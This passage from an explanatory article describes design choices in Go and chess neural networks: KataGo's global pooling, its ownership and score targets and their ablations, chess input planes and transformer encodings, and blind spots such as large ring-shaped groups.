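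The experiment removed the liberty, ladder and safe-area inputs together, so the effect of the ladder planes alone is unknown. It also measured overall strength instead of the number of ladder mistakes. The effect may shrink with longer training. AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a network can become superhuman without these inputs, so the experiment is better evidence that they save training time than that they raise the final level of play.

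### Pooling information from the whole board

Global pooling changes what the network can compute from its input. In the star-and-moon network, it came at the end and reduced each feature map to one number. KataGo also uses it inside two or three of its blocks, where it brings information from the entire board back to each point:

1. From each of a set of feature maps, the network takes the average, the average scaled by the width of the board, and the maximum.
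2. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights to get one adjustment for each of the other feature maps.
3. It adds that adjustment at every point of the map.

A ko is a position in which each player could keep recapturing a single stone if the rules allowed repetition. The player who may not recapture at once has to make a threat elsewhere first, so a move in one corner can depend on a fight in another. If a feature map responds wherever there is a ko fight, its maximum indicates whether there is one anywhere on the board, and pooling makes this available to every point in one step. Wu also notes that strong players prefer simpler moves when they are ahead, which requires knowing the state of the whole board.

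In the ablation, pooling made little difference early in training and became more useful later. It can't replace tracing a group, because a network could use an average to calculate the number of groups on the board minus the number of holes, but not to identify which group had the hole.

### Predicting who owns each point

The result of a game is a single win or loss, even though it depends on what happened everywhere on the board. KataGo's network therefore also has to predict which player will own each point at the end. This adds another term to the training loss:

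−*w* Σ *o*(*l*, *p*) log *ô*(*l*, *p*)

The sum is over every point *l* and both players *p*. The target *o* is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is *ô*. The weight *w* is 1.5 divided by the number of points, so the whole board counts about as much as the game result, which also has a weight of 1.5.

Wu suggests that this helps locate the network's mistakes during training. Suppose KataGo predicted a win but lost because it misjudged one group in the upper left. The game result shows only that the overall prediction was wrong. KataGo's value head calculates this prediction from averages over the board, so the error sends the same correction to every point of a feature map. Earlier layers can respond differently at different points, but the label doesn't identify the upper left as the cause.

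The ownership target does identify it. If the network predicted a 95% chance of owning each point there and the opponent took them all, the error signal at each one is 0.95. Where the network made the same prediction and was right, the signal is 0.05. The correction is therefore 19 times as strong at the misjudged points, and the network should need fewer games to learn what it got wrong.

KataGo also predicts the final score, which distinguishes a narrow defeat from a heavy one. One loss term rewards the network for giving a high probability to the exact score, and a second rewards predictions close to it. If the network gives all its probability to one wrong score, the second term's penalty before weighting is 1 when that score is one point off and 35 when it is 35 points off.

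Removing the ownership and score targets lowered KataGo's rating by 190 Elo points, the largest drop in the table above. The targets still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when the program was already about as strong as a professional. Wu proposes that, in general, when a target is a sum or logical combination of smaller events, predicting those events as well is likely to help. The intermediate labels that make parity easier to learn are another example.

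An ownership target should also discourage some shortcuts, because a network that predicted the winner from an incidental cue would still have a high loss if it couldn't predict who owned each point. But self-play can produce wrong ownership labels as well as wrong results. If each copy of the network misses a capture, the labels reinforce the mistake at every point of the group.

### Input planes in chess

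Programmers have also found that the choice of input matters in chess, where pieces can affect distant squares in a single move. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero-style networks on over a million games between strong human players. They removed two of the original 39 input planes and added 15. The new planes mark all of a player's pieces together, show which pieces are giving check, and give the number of pieces of each type a player has and how this compares with the opponent's. Another shows whether each side has only one bishop, with the two bishops on squares of opposite colours.

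The network could have worked out all of this from the original planes. The new inputs added 97 Elo points (±30) but, like AlphaGo's liberty planes, barely changed the network's accuracy in predicting moves, which rose from 58.63% to 58.67%. The error in predicting results did fall, from 0.4448 to 0.4371, so the network seems to have become better at judging positions.

Czech and colleagues made a similar change to the training targets. Their network predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, along with the number of moves left in the game, instead of a single value. This added 33 points (±19). Making both changes to an AlphaZero-style convolutional network added about 180 points, compared with about 30 for switching to a hybrid that included transformer blocks.

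One of the planes they removed gave the colour of the player to move. White has an advantage in chess, so a network could have used this plane as a shortcut, favouring White without examining the position. But they changed all the planes at once, and their analysis of the original network suggests that the colour plane had little influence, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the colour plane prevented a shortcut.

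More recent work on chess transformers has focused on how the network represents relations between squares. A transformer has no built-in information about which squares are neighbours. If it receives the board as a list read row by row, the last square of one row comes right before the first square of the next, although they are on opposite sides of the board. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found that playing strength depended heavily on how the attention mechanism encoded position. *Chessformer* (2026) gives the network one input for each of the 64 squares, describing what was on that square in the current and earlier positions, and argues that some other encodings fit the geometry of chess badly. Such encodings are also hand-made knowledge, but they tell the network how squares relate instead of giving it the answer to a particular calculation.

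### Weaknesses nobody foresaw

A computed input can only fix a weakness that someone has recognised. Go players have known about ladders for centuries, so KataGo's developer knew what to compute. But the input planes cover only ladders in which every move by the chaser leaves the chased group with one liberty. Players also use looser chases that leave it with two, and the network has to evaluate those without a computed input.

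KataGo's input includes planes that mark groups with one, two or three liberties, but KataGo still lost large ring-shaped groups. A ring with six liberties and a ring with 16 both have zeros in all three planes, and by the time a ring has only three liberties left, it may be too late to save it. Programs that use raw input like AlphaZero's, such as ELF OpenGo, also misjudged these groups, so the weakness doesn't depend on whether the input includes liberties.

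To detect the danger earlier, the network has to count the liberties itself and compare them with those of the surrounding groups. Separate planes for higher counts might help. AlphaGo had one for each count up to seven and another for eight or more. None of the ablations tests this on rings, and even with an exact count, the network would still have to determine whether the group inside the ring can survive.

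The "gift" failure is another example. KataGo's input plane for illegal repetitions marks the recapture only after the opponent has taken the two stones. Before KataGo gives them up, the network or the search still has to predict that the recapture will be illegal.

New inputs can also provide new cues, as the history planes did for the Go networks that a meaningless stone could distract.

Finding an unforeseen weakness requires correct answers from some other source. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 problems on the full-sized board for which automatic solvers have proved whether a group can survive. Researchers could use such proofs to check a network without relying on another network's judgement. The solvers search only the part of the board that affects the answer, so positions in which distant stones matter, such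 as long ladders, are likely to be among the hardest for them.
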